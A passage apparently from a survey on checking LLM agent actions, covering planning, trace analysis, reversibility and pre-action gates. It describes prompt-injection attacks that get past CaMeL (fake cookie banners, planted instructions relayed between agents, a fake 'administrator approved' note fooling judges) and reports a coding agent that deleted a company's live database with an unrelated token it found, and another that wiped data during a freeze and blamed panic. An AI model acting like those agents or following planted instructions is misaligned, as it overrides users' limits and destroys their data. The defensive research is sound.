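Robots often face this problem because people move furniture. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to fetch a television remote control. A language model writes a program that ends by sending the robot to the point (3, 2). The point is free at the time, so a check based on the original map would approve the program, but an obstacle may block the point before the robot gets there.

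Their system, VeBot, splits the check in two. Before the robot moves, VeBot checks everything that doesn't depend on the surroundings, for instance that the program starts the robot's mapping system before it asks for navigation. The rest of the check happens in stages during the run:

1. VeBot goes through the next instructions and compares each with the latest sensor data. To drive forward, the robot needs enough free space ahead. To grasp a cup, it needs the cup within reach of its arm.
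2. It stops at the first instruction it can't approve, and the robot carries out the ones before it.
3. The robot updates its map, and VeBot continues from where it stopped.

If an instruction leads into an area the robot hasn't mapped, the robot drives to a nearby point and looks again. If the robot can't reach the target, VeBot sends the reason to the language model, which rewrites that part of the program. Nie and colleagues tested VeBot in simulation and on a real robot with an arm, and report that it succeeded more often than existing methods, even with small language models.

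Checking in stages shortens the gap between check and action, but an obstacle can still move while the robot carries out an approved stage. The trace would record any collision, but too late to prevent it. By contrast, the bookkeeping firm can use software to remove the gap altogether. The payment service could look up the approval and make the transfer as one indivisible operation, so that the approval could not be withdrawn in between.

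### The plan depends on values that nobody knows yet

The amount in the invoice plan is unknown when the model writes the plan, so the solver checks the plan for every possible amount. Covering every possibility is harder when the unknown value is text, particularly if an attacker may have written it.

CaMeL, a system that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, limits the damage such values can do. It uses two language models. One sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes the entire program. The other reads the outside data but can't call any tools, so all it can do is return a value for the program to use. Suppose a user asks CaMeL to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. Adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, the program might be:

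```
1  messages = read_channel("general")
2  address = extract(messages, "Bob's email address")
3  send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

As in Meijer's method, the program is already fixed, so an instruction that an attacker posts in the channel can't add a step. But the attacker could post a false address for Bob, and line 3 would then send the message to the attacker.

To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the arguments' labels against a policy. A policy that requires a trusted source for the recipient's address would block line 3.

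It would also block line 3 when the address was genuine. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, and they attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Their system and CaMeL both blocked 17 of the 97 plans. Another 22 plans passed both systems but failed to do what the user wanted.

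CaMeL applies its policies during the run, and some of them can't be checked earlier. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to rewrite 28 of CaMeL's policies so that a checker could apply them to the plan in advance. They fully succeeded with 22, but most of the other six depended on facts such as who can currently open a shared file.

Later work found several ways around CaMeL's protection.

**A false reading of the screen can trigger the wrong branch.** *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their plans include routine branches such as "if there is a cookie banner, close it". An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, and the agent will click on it and land on the attacker's site, even though every step was in the plan. Foerster and colleagues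 call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation, but versions of the attack got past both defences. Labels are little help here because it is hard to write a useful policy for a click at certain coordinates without knowing what is there.

**Labels can miss what a program didn't do.** Suppose a program sets `delay` to false, and changes it to true if Alder's invoice exceeds 10,000 euros. Otherwise, the program skips the change and `delay` keeps its original, harmless label, even though its value now reveals that the invoice is not above 10,000 euros. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their own extension of CaMeL inherits this weakness, which other researchers had pointed out. Tallam and Miller add that a program can leak a number by repeating a harmless request that many times, because anyone who can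 see the access log can count the requests.

**Protection can fail when one agent passes untrusted data to another.** Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. Each agent followed its own plan exactly, but the messaging agent had treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its plan sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address.

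Such attacks were rare in the larger test. Averaged over five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% of runs when each agent used CaMeL. None succeeded once the agents passed untrusted values to each other separately from instructions.

Some of these faults are much easier to see in a finished trace than others. The extra email about the job applicants is easy to spot because nobody asked for it. The message to the false Bob looks normal unless the reader knows Bob's real address or the trace includes the labels. The leak through `delay` breaches rule C if the value affects another client's mail, and no single trace can show that effect.

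### The next steps depend on what the agent finds

For some tasks, an agent can't write a full plan in advance, even one that leaves some values to be filled in later. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. Before the agent opens the email, the plan can't go much further than "read the email". If the agent then takes its next steps from the email, it does what CaMeL and Baya are designed to prevent.

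How often this happens depends on the work. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no such task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. An ordinary program was enough for 81% of the tasks, and the other 19% needed a language model only to interpret text along the way. Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% for an agent that had the same information about the sites but chose its steps one at a time. Baya was slower, taking 327 seconds per task compared with the other agent's 87.

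Peters-Gill and colleagues got the opposite result on the industrial tasks, where using CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures they examined came from committing to a plan too early, for example when a tool's result showed that the task needed another step. Baya probably did better partly because Chow and colleagues had described each website's operations by hand. They expect agents that plan as they go to remain better for exploration and for sites that change often.

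One remedy is to write a branch for everything that might happen. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in a plan never ran. Even so, of 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without this protection, it completed only 31 with the protection when given one attempt, and 62 when given five.

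The agent can also plan in stages, as VeBot does. It could verify and run a short plan that reads the email, then write another plan for the rest of the task. The checker must carry over what has already happened, such as which invoices the manager has approved. It can then prove that the new plan obeys rule A, but not that it is what the user wanted, because the email influenced that plan. Baya therefore writes a new program only after an error, and its planning model sees the error message but none of the site's content. If a task turns out to need something new, Chow and colleagues suggest that the agent explain the problem to the user and ask for an updated request.

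Checking the trace works just as well for an agent that never had a plan. The automaton for rule A uses only the calls and their results, so it would detect a payment without approval whether or not the assistant had planned it. It is harder to tell from the trace whether the boss or an attacker asked for the payment, because the trace then has to record which text led to each call.

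## Do irreversible actions make trace analysis too late?

Trace analysis is too late if the damage becomes permanent before the firm checks the trace. Suppose the assistant pays invoice 1042 without approval at noon on Tuesday, and the firm's bank lets customers cancel a transfer until six that evening. If the firm checks its traces every hour, it finds the breach by one o'clock and can cancel the payment. If it checks them overnight, it finds the same breach after the deadline to cancel has passed.

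A later check can prevent lasting harm only if

time to detect + time to repair < time until the harm is permanent

The time to detect runs from the action and includes the wait for the next check. The time to repair includes finding someone who can do it. If the recipient opens an email at once, there is almost no time to detect and repair the mistake, so no later check is fast enough. There is no deadline for restoring a file if a good backup is kept permanently.

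The repair can fail even when the condition is met. A successful repair also doesn't prevent harm in the meantime, such as a shop going two days without its database before getting it back.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and identified the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when a credential didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume contained the live data and its backups. By Crane's account, the deletion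 took one call and nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's managers on social media within ten minutes, but the volume was already gone. Even a monitor that read the trace a second after the call would have been too late to stop the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect their cars.

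Railway recovered the data on Sunday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of disaster. The agent's call had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive, so nearly all of the repair time was spent finding out that the data could be restored.

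Railway confirms the main events: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the call deleted the volume immediately, and the data was recovered. The nine seconds, the ten minutes and the age of the old backup come from Crane. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, reports a 30-hour outage, but that figure matches the time between the incident and Crane's account of it. By then customers were working again with large gaps in their records, and the missing data was restored only later. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but the broadest was the easiest to create.

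The reason for the deletion is the least certain part of the account because it comes from the agent. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An explanation that a language model writes after the event may not describe what led to the call. The trace can show that the agent called the deletion tool without first reading the documentation, but it can't confirm that the agent made this guess. The same problem arose earlier, in July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped live data during a freeze on changes and afterwards blamed panic (Fortune, 2025).

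If the agent did guess, verifying its plan might not have helped either. A checker whose contract limited the deletion to the staging environment would have approved the call.

### Forty-eight hours to change one's mind

When someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours so the customer could recover it. The API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

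This raises the right-hand side of the timing condition from zero to 48 hours, which no improvement in monitoring could have done. But someone still has to read the trace within those 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening and the operator reads the traces at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone. Even with the delay, a program may lose access to its database until someone reverses the deletion.

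### A television season without a backup

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The case is still a useful comparison because a check must come before a deletion to prevent it, whether a person or an AI agent deletes the files.

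When an AI agent reportedly deleted an entire season of a reality TV show, the backup had failed. According to Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, the raw footage survived, so the producers could re-edit the whole season, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. Without a working backup, noticing the deletion sooner would not have restored that work.

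### Why the action alone doesn't settle it

PocketOS and the producers both lost files through a deletion, but only PocketOS got its data back, because a working copy existed elsewhere. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the action, and a label on the tool can't cover every circumstance.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

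1. Someone has recorded the whole earlier state.
2. The operator can put it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

The television edit failed the first condition. PocketOS met it, thanks to the disaster backups, but failed the second because only Railway could use them. A detailed trace may satisfy the first condition if it records the old value of everything the agent changed, but it does not let the operator restore those values.

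Waghmare and Sufi also tested closing a browser tab that contained an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The versions and test methods differed, so the browsers themselves may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the results show that the effect of a tool called `close_tab` is sometimes reversible and sometimes not.

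### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) is the most systematic treatment of which actions an agent can undo. It deals with users who change their request halfway through a run, but an operator who finds a breach in a trace has the same problem. The paper sorts actions into four classes and works out what it takes to change course after each.

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost of changing course |
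|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | leaves the outside world as it was | reading a file | none |
| Reversible | has an exact inverse | creating a file, then deleting it | the cost of the inverse, usually small |
| Compensable | has no exact inverse, but a later action leads to an acceptable state | booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee | always above zero |
| Irreversible | has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | deleting the only copy of some data | the agent can't fully meet the new request |

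"Idempotent" is a poor name for the first class, because programmers normally use it for an action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, and that is also true of many deletions.

In symbols, an action a is reversible if there is another action a⁻¹ such that doing a and then a⁻¹ is the same as doing nothing:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ identity

Zhai and colleagues call the last column of the table the Irreversibility Cost Principle. A better planner or a more capable model can't lower these costs once the agent has acted. The operator can lower them only by changing the tools or the order of the work: adding a way to compensate, making actions reversible by default as Railway did, or moving irreversible steps towards the end. Moving them helps because, according to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an early irreversible action limits every correction the agent could make afterwards.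 For example, the invoice assistant should mail the receipt only after the bank has confirmed the payment.

The principle follows from the definitions, so it is hard to dispute, but it is only as useful as the classification. Another of their claims is doubtful. They define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its tools in the first two classes, and conclude that a run of n steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard to undo. If two of the invoice assistant's four tools are in those classes, a run of 100 calls should contain at least 50 such actions. But an assistant that reads 98 invoices and pays one makes far fewer. The claim holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

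Zhai and colleagues also show how to lose as little work as possible. The agent searches its trace for the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for what it can from there on, and replans the rest. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, they compared this method with several alternatives, including starting from scratch. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

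| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed steps thrown away per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Start again from scratch | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Going back to the first conflict gave nearly the same quality as restarting and preserved far more work, but used somewhat more tokens. When the check happens after the run, this method depends on finding the right step, which even the best checkers often fail to do in long traces.

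### Compensation

Database designers have long had to deal with work they can't simply roll back. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction split into steps, each with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order. If the invoice assistant recorded a payment in the ledger, sent the money and then discovered a mistake, it would first ask the supplier for a refund and then correct the ledger.

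*SagaLLM*, by Chang and Geng (2025), applies this to groups of language-model agents. It saves each step's inputs, outputs and context, and a graph of which steps depend on which. After a single failure, it compensates one step. After a larger failure, it uses the graph to compensate several steps in a suitable order. The record matters because the repair may come many steps later, when the agent that acted is no longer available.

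SagaLLM relies on a language model to work out the compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that leaves recovery to ordinary code, which logs every side effect as the agent works. Developers can also specify which action compensates for which. In the paper's comparison with SagaLLM, repeated replanning sometimes caused a lot of unnecessary compensation. Neither system helps if a tool has side effects but no compensating action.

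Compensation also leaves lasting effects, even when it succeeds. After a refund, the supplier has handled the money twice, the bank may have charged a fee, and the client has a receipt for a payment that was reversed.

### Rating 536 tools

To treat irreversible actions differently, an operator first needs to identify them. Waghmare and Sufi proposed five levels, called Reversibility Classes, and rated 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. A tool gets the level of its most serious possible effect, but the arguments of a particular call can lower that level. An unrated tool counts as R4 unless it has trusted labels.

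| Level | Meaning | Suggested default | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | no outside effect | act freely | 333 |
| R1 | the operator can restore the earlier state exactly | act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | a further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | ask, or stay within a budget | 18 |
| R3 | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask each time | 39 |
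| R4 | irreversible | never act alone | 115 |

By this rating, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything (57%) are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi made these draft ratings with help from AI. The ratings don't show how often agents do irreversible damage, since an agent may rarely use the riskiest tools.

Waghmare and Sufi also used a fixed rule to convert the suppliers' labels, such as "read-only", into levels, and compared these with their own ratings for 481 tools. The levels differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The labels implied a higher level for 85 and a lower one for 33. The suppliers had labelled as read-only ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated irreversible. The levels differed for all 13 compensable tools because the labels cannot express compensation. The comparison doesn't show which rating is right, but an operator who relied on the labels alone would treat many tools differently.

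The ratings themselves are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings (50.7%) matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. This was one co-author's review, and for most tools Sufi approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so the figure doesn't measure agreement between independent experts. Still, the review mostly raised ratings, and it used R1 for only two tools even though the sample included all 31 with a draft rating of R1. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. Often these can't be determined from a tool's documentation because they depend on where the operator uses the tool.

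### When undoing erases someone else's work

Restoring an old copy can itself cause damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a colleague's edit to another paragraph, and then undid the agent's change in three ways.

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | erases the colleague's work | erases the colleague's work |
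| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | removes only the agent's edit | leaves the file alone |

The result was the same for all four versions of the file tested. Restoring the saved copy reproduced the original file exactly, so a test that only compared the file before and after would have counted the restoration as a success.

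Databases and version control had similar problems. The agent created a database table, and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had originally, but it also deleted the colleague's row. In Git, which stores successive versions of files, the agent saved a version and a contributor then saved another. The usual command for undoing the latest version removed the contributor's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

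The longer a breach goes unnoticed, the more later work a restoration can erase, even if the backup never expires. The bookkeeping firm could remove Tuesday's mistaken payment by restoring Monday's ledger. It would lose one day's entries if it noticed the mistake on Wednesday, but a month's entries if it noticed a month later.

A mistaken check can also cause unnecessary repairs. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents falsely accused of an error sometimes rolled back or deleted correct work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, overcorrection fell by about 72% when a gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Trace checkers raise enough false alarms to make this a practical concern. An operator who connects a trace checker to an automatic undo should be at least as careful with the undo as with the original action.

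### Looking for a way back before acting

If an operator can't rely on a repair afterwards, the agent could look for one before it acts. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a gate. When the agent proposes a change, the gate searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough.

The search uses a handwritten list of how each tool's effects relate to those of others. An exact inverse gets a score equal to its weight w, a number up to 1 for how confident the list's author is. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a deadline, gets its weight if the condition holds and zero otherwise. A compensating action gets

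w × (1 − loss)

where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. Actions that permanently use something up, or have effects outside the system, get zero. The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

Suppose the invoice assistant proposes to enter an invoice in the ledger and pay it. The ledger entry can be reversed exactly, so it scores 1. The payment can be reversed by a refund, which has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 and so scores 0.855. The sequence also scores 0.855, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the assistant may continue. If it also proposes to mail a receipt, the sequence's score drops to zero because nothing can unsend the mail.

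Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest got worse. In the shop, one model's score fell by 0.24. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, though customers may have been entitled to them.

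The search for an undo sequence may not have produced the gains. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, a version that had almost no inverses to find, and so blocked nearly every change, improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The researchers also never ran the undo sequences to see whether they worked, and a task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

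Whether an action can be reversed is also a separate question from whether it is permitted. Paying approved invoices is the assistant's job, even if the firm can't get the money back. Changing a supplier's bank details in the ledger is easy to reverse, but it could be very expensive if the next payment goes out before the details are corrected.

### Disclosure

Backups don't help when an agent reveals a secret. If the assistant mails Alder's invoices to Birch, the firm still has its copy, but Birch now has one too. Deleting the message from the server doesn't change what Birch has read. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly distinguishes undoing a command from undoing its consequences: reverting a file doesn't withdraw a release that contained it, and cancelling a call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied.

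The two classifications treat email differently. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders at R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Both can be right, depending on what was wrong with the email. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but not a leak of Alder's finances. A few leaks can be remedied in other ways, such as changing a leaked password so that the old one no longer works.

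Disclosure is also easy to overlook, because a call that appears only to read can send information out, for instance in the address of a web page. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule that asked for approval whenever the agent changed something would have paused 18 of them. Their own guard would have paused all 29, because once an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send that data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. It would have paused the other 11 only because it treats web visits as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval only nine more times than the simple rule (1,904 versus 1,895). These figures come from replaying old records, so they don't show how the agents or their users would have reacted to a pause.

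Trace analysis may still be in time if the firm holds outgoing messages for an hour and checks the trace before sending them. The hold works for the same reason as Railway's 48 hours. Once a message has arrived, the timing condition can't be met.

### What a late check is still good for

Many of an agent's actions are easy to reverse, and it is often better to check these afterwards. If the invoice assistant only prepares draft payments that the bank will send the next morning, the firm can check the day's traces in the evening and delete any bad drafts, without ever making the assistant wait. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi suggest acting and then notifying as the default for R1 actions.

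Checking the trace after an irreversible mistake can still prevent the next one. Suppose the firm pays 10,000 invoices a year and 2% of them are large and urgent, so the faulty plan leads to 200 unapproved payments a year. If the firm checks traces every working day, it will typically discover the fault after one or two of these payments, compared with about 50 if it checks once a quarter. The first payment may be lost in either case, but the firm can correct line 2 before making most of the others.

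The trace also helps establish who was responsible. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway for the loss at PocketOS, while Railway's chief executive pointed to an agent with an overly powerful token. A record of the token and the call shows which safeguards were missing, though not how to divide the blame. In Sweden, the investigation moved the blame from an AI agent to a person. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier, so that people affected by it can challenge it without reproducing the whole trace.

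The record can improve the rules only if someone acts on it. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website. Railway did not remove this difference until after the PocketOS deletion.

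## What can a check before each action enforce?

A gate checks the trace of calls made so far with the agent's proposed call added to the end. For rule A, it can use the same automaton that checks the trace after a run. When the gate blocks Tuesday's payment of invoice 1042, the invoice stays "unapproved" instead of moving to "breached". If the manager then approves the invoice, the assistant can propose the payment again and the gate will allow it.

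*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, any money transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient isn't a verified family member, the agent has to ask the user to confirm. Other rules stop the run, carry out a fixed corrective action, or make the language model re-examine its decision. In tests on agents that run code, rules written by people prevented over 90% of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous actions.

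A gate can block only the calls that reach it. If the invoice assistant could also reach the bank through a script, a gate on `pay` would miss the scripted payments. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, and eight arrangements of the controls along them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor can keep a run within its policy whatever the agent proposes, as long as every effect passes through the monitor and the monitor correctly identifies what each call does.

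### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program and can do nothing except stop it. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. There are three reasons:

- The monitor watches one run at a time, so the policy must judge each run on its own. This excludes rule C, which compares runs.
- The monitor doesn't know what comes next. If the calls so far would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor can't let the program get that far, because the program might end there. This excludes rule B, because a run that ends between the payment and the receipt is unacceptable.
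- The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show in a finite part of the trace.

Together, these conditions describe a safety property.

Schneider calls the automata for such policies security automata. His example policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton moves from "no file read" to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on it rejects any attempt to send.

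That ban also shows how a monitor can protect secrets, even though secrecy itself isn't a safety property. The monitor enforces a stricter rule that implies the one its operator wants. A program that sends nothing after reading a file can't send the file's contents. To enforce rule C this way, the bookkeeping firm could let each run read only one client's invoices. If separate runs share nothing, mail to Birch then can't depend on Alder's invoices. But the assistant could then no longer work through a whole day's invoices in one run, even when all its mail would have been harmless.

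### Events that a gate can't prevent

Rule B becomes a safety property if the receipt is due within 24 hours, but a gate still can't enforce it. If the assistant pays an invoice at noon on Monday and has sent no receipt by noon on Tuesday, the passing of time breaks the rule, and a gate can't block that.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore distinguish controllable events, which a monitor can prevent, from events it can only observe. They add one condition to the definition of a safety property. If a run σ breaks an enforceable policy P, the violation must already be certain at a step the monitor could have prevented:

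σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃ i : step i is controllable ∧ ∀ β : σ[first i steps] β ∉ P

One of their examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this policy by refusing logins, even though it can't prevent the failure or stop time. Another example requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can't enforce this policy, because it can't stop time or make the system deliver.

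The gate also cannot prevent a manager from withdrawing approval, but it can enforce rule A by observing the withdrawal. If the automaton for rule A returns an invoice from "approved" to "unapproved" when the manager withdraws approval at 10:05, the gate will block the payment at 10:10.

### Holding calls back

Some monitors can do more than stop a run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back an action while making it appear to the program to have succeeded, then carry it out later if the rest of the sequence turns out to be acceptable.

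Such a monitor could enforce rule B by holding each payment until the assistant asks to send the receipt, then making the payment and sending the receipt. If the assistant never asks, the monitor doesn't make the payment, so the rule holds.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points at which everything so far is acceptable. Rule B qualifies if the assistant finishes each invoice before it starts the next. If the assistant instead always pays the next invoice before sending the receipt for the previous one, every payment eventually gets its receipt, but after the first payment one is always outstanding. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where it can release the calls in their original order.

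Pretending also fails when the program needs a real answer from outside. If a monitor only pretends to send an email, no reply will come, and a bank won't confirm a transfer it hasn't received. The monitor could invent a confirmation, but if the bank later refused the transfer, the assistant would have been working from a false record.

Effects are easier to hold back when they are changes inside a computer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind for agents that run shell commands. The system runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, intercepts its network requests, and works out from the operating system's records what the command did. It makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests only if the policy allows them. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it,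 and then repeats the upload with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because by then it has labelled the report as sensitive.

Since Tether monitors what a command does, it can also check a script whose effects aren't clear from its text. On two benchmarks, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Some false alarms are inevitable because Tether treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data between them. Its scope excludes effects it can't trace in detail, such as database queries, and attacks that break no rule about data or access.

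### When a call can't be taken back

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents whose calls take effect immediately and can't be retracted. Ray's gate can allow, block or replace a proposed call. It should be sound and also transparent, which means that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes complies with the policy.

Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine, for every finite sequence of calls, whether the sequence has already broken the policy. Such a gate blocks each call that would make the sequence so far break the policy.

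Rule B shows why no other policy will do. Imagine a careful assistant and a forgetful one:

careful: `pay`, `send_receipt`, and then nothing more

forgetful: `pay`, and then nothing more

When the gate decides about the payment, it has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it allows the payment, the forgetful assistant breaks rule B and the gate can't get the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with the careful assistant, which would have obeyed the rule. No gate can therefore be both sound and transparent for rule B.

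Blocking the payment at random doesn't solve the problem. A gate that blocks it with probability q interferes with the careful assistant with probability q and lets the forgetful one break the rule with probability 1 − q. Replacing the payment with a different action also interferes with the careful assistant, and replacing it with an equivalent payment still lets the forgetful one break the rule.

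The general proof applies the same reasoning at every step. If a policy isn't a safety property, it forbids some endless run even though every beginning of that run could still have a compliant ending. The gate has to allow each call because a compliant run could begin the same way, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

The firm can still get most of what it wants from rule B. It could combine `pay` and `send_receipt` into one tool, so that the receipt no longer depends on the assistant. Or it could have the gate enforce a related safety rule, "no new payment while a receipt is outstanding". The assistant could then leave at most one payment without a receipt.

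A gate that checks each action before it runs can enforce many ordinary business rules. Ray's examples include a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn access. The gate has to store only a running total for the limit and a yes-or-no flag for the ban.

### When a language model judges the call

Another of Ray's examples is a ban on emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A gate can look up the recipient, but a language model has to judge whether the text contains personal information. The model will sometimes miss a violation and sometimes block a harmless call. A stricter threshold reduces the misses but blocks more harmless calls. The information available to the model limits how good this trade-off can be, and combining several judges that use only the same information cannot overcome that limit.

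Better information can help a judge that is able to use it. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, which differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that ignored the source would identify the unauthorised version half the time. A model with 3 billion parameters identified it 56% of the time, and one with 7 billion identified it 97% of the time.

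Even rare misses add up over a long run. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempted violations gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo's 97 user instructions and 35 attacker instructions. When Ray set the thresholds to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything because there were too few attacks. The method needs at least 19 attacks to certify a 5% rate, and Ray used only half of the 35 to set each threshold. At the more informative 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests.

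Unverified claims can also sway judges. When Ray added a short note saying an administrator had already approved the action, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Such a note would not affect the automaton for rule A, because it uses only the result of `get_approval`.

### What the agent does after a refusal

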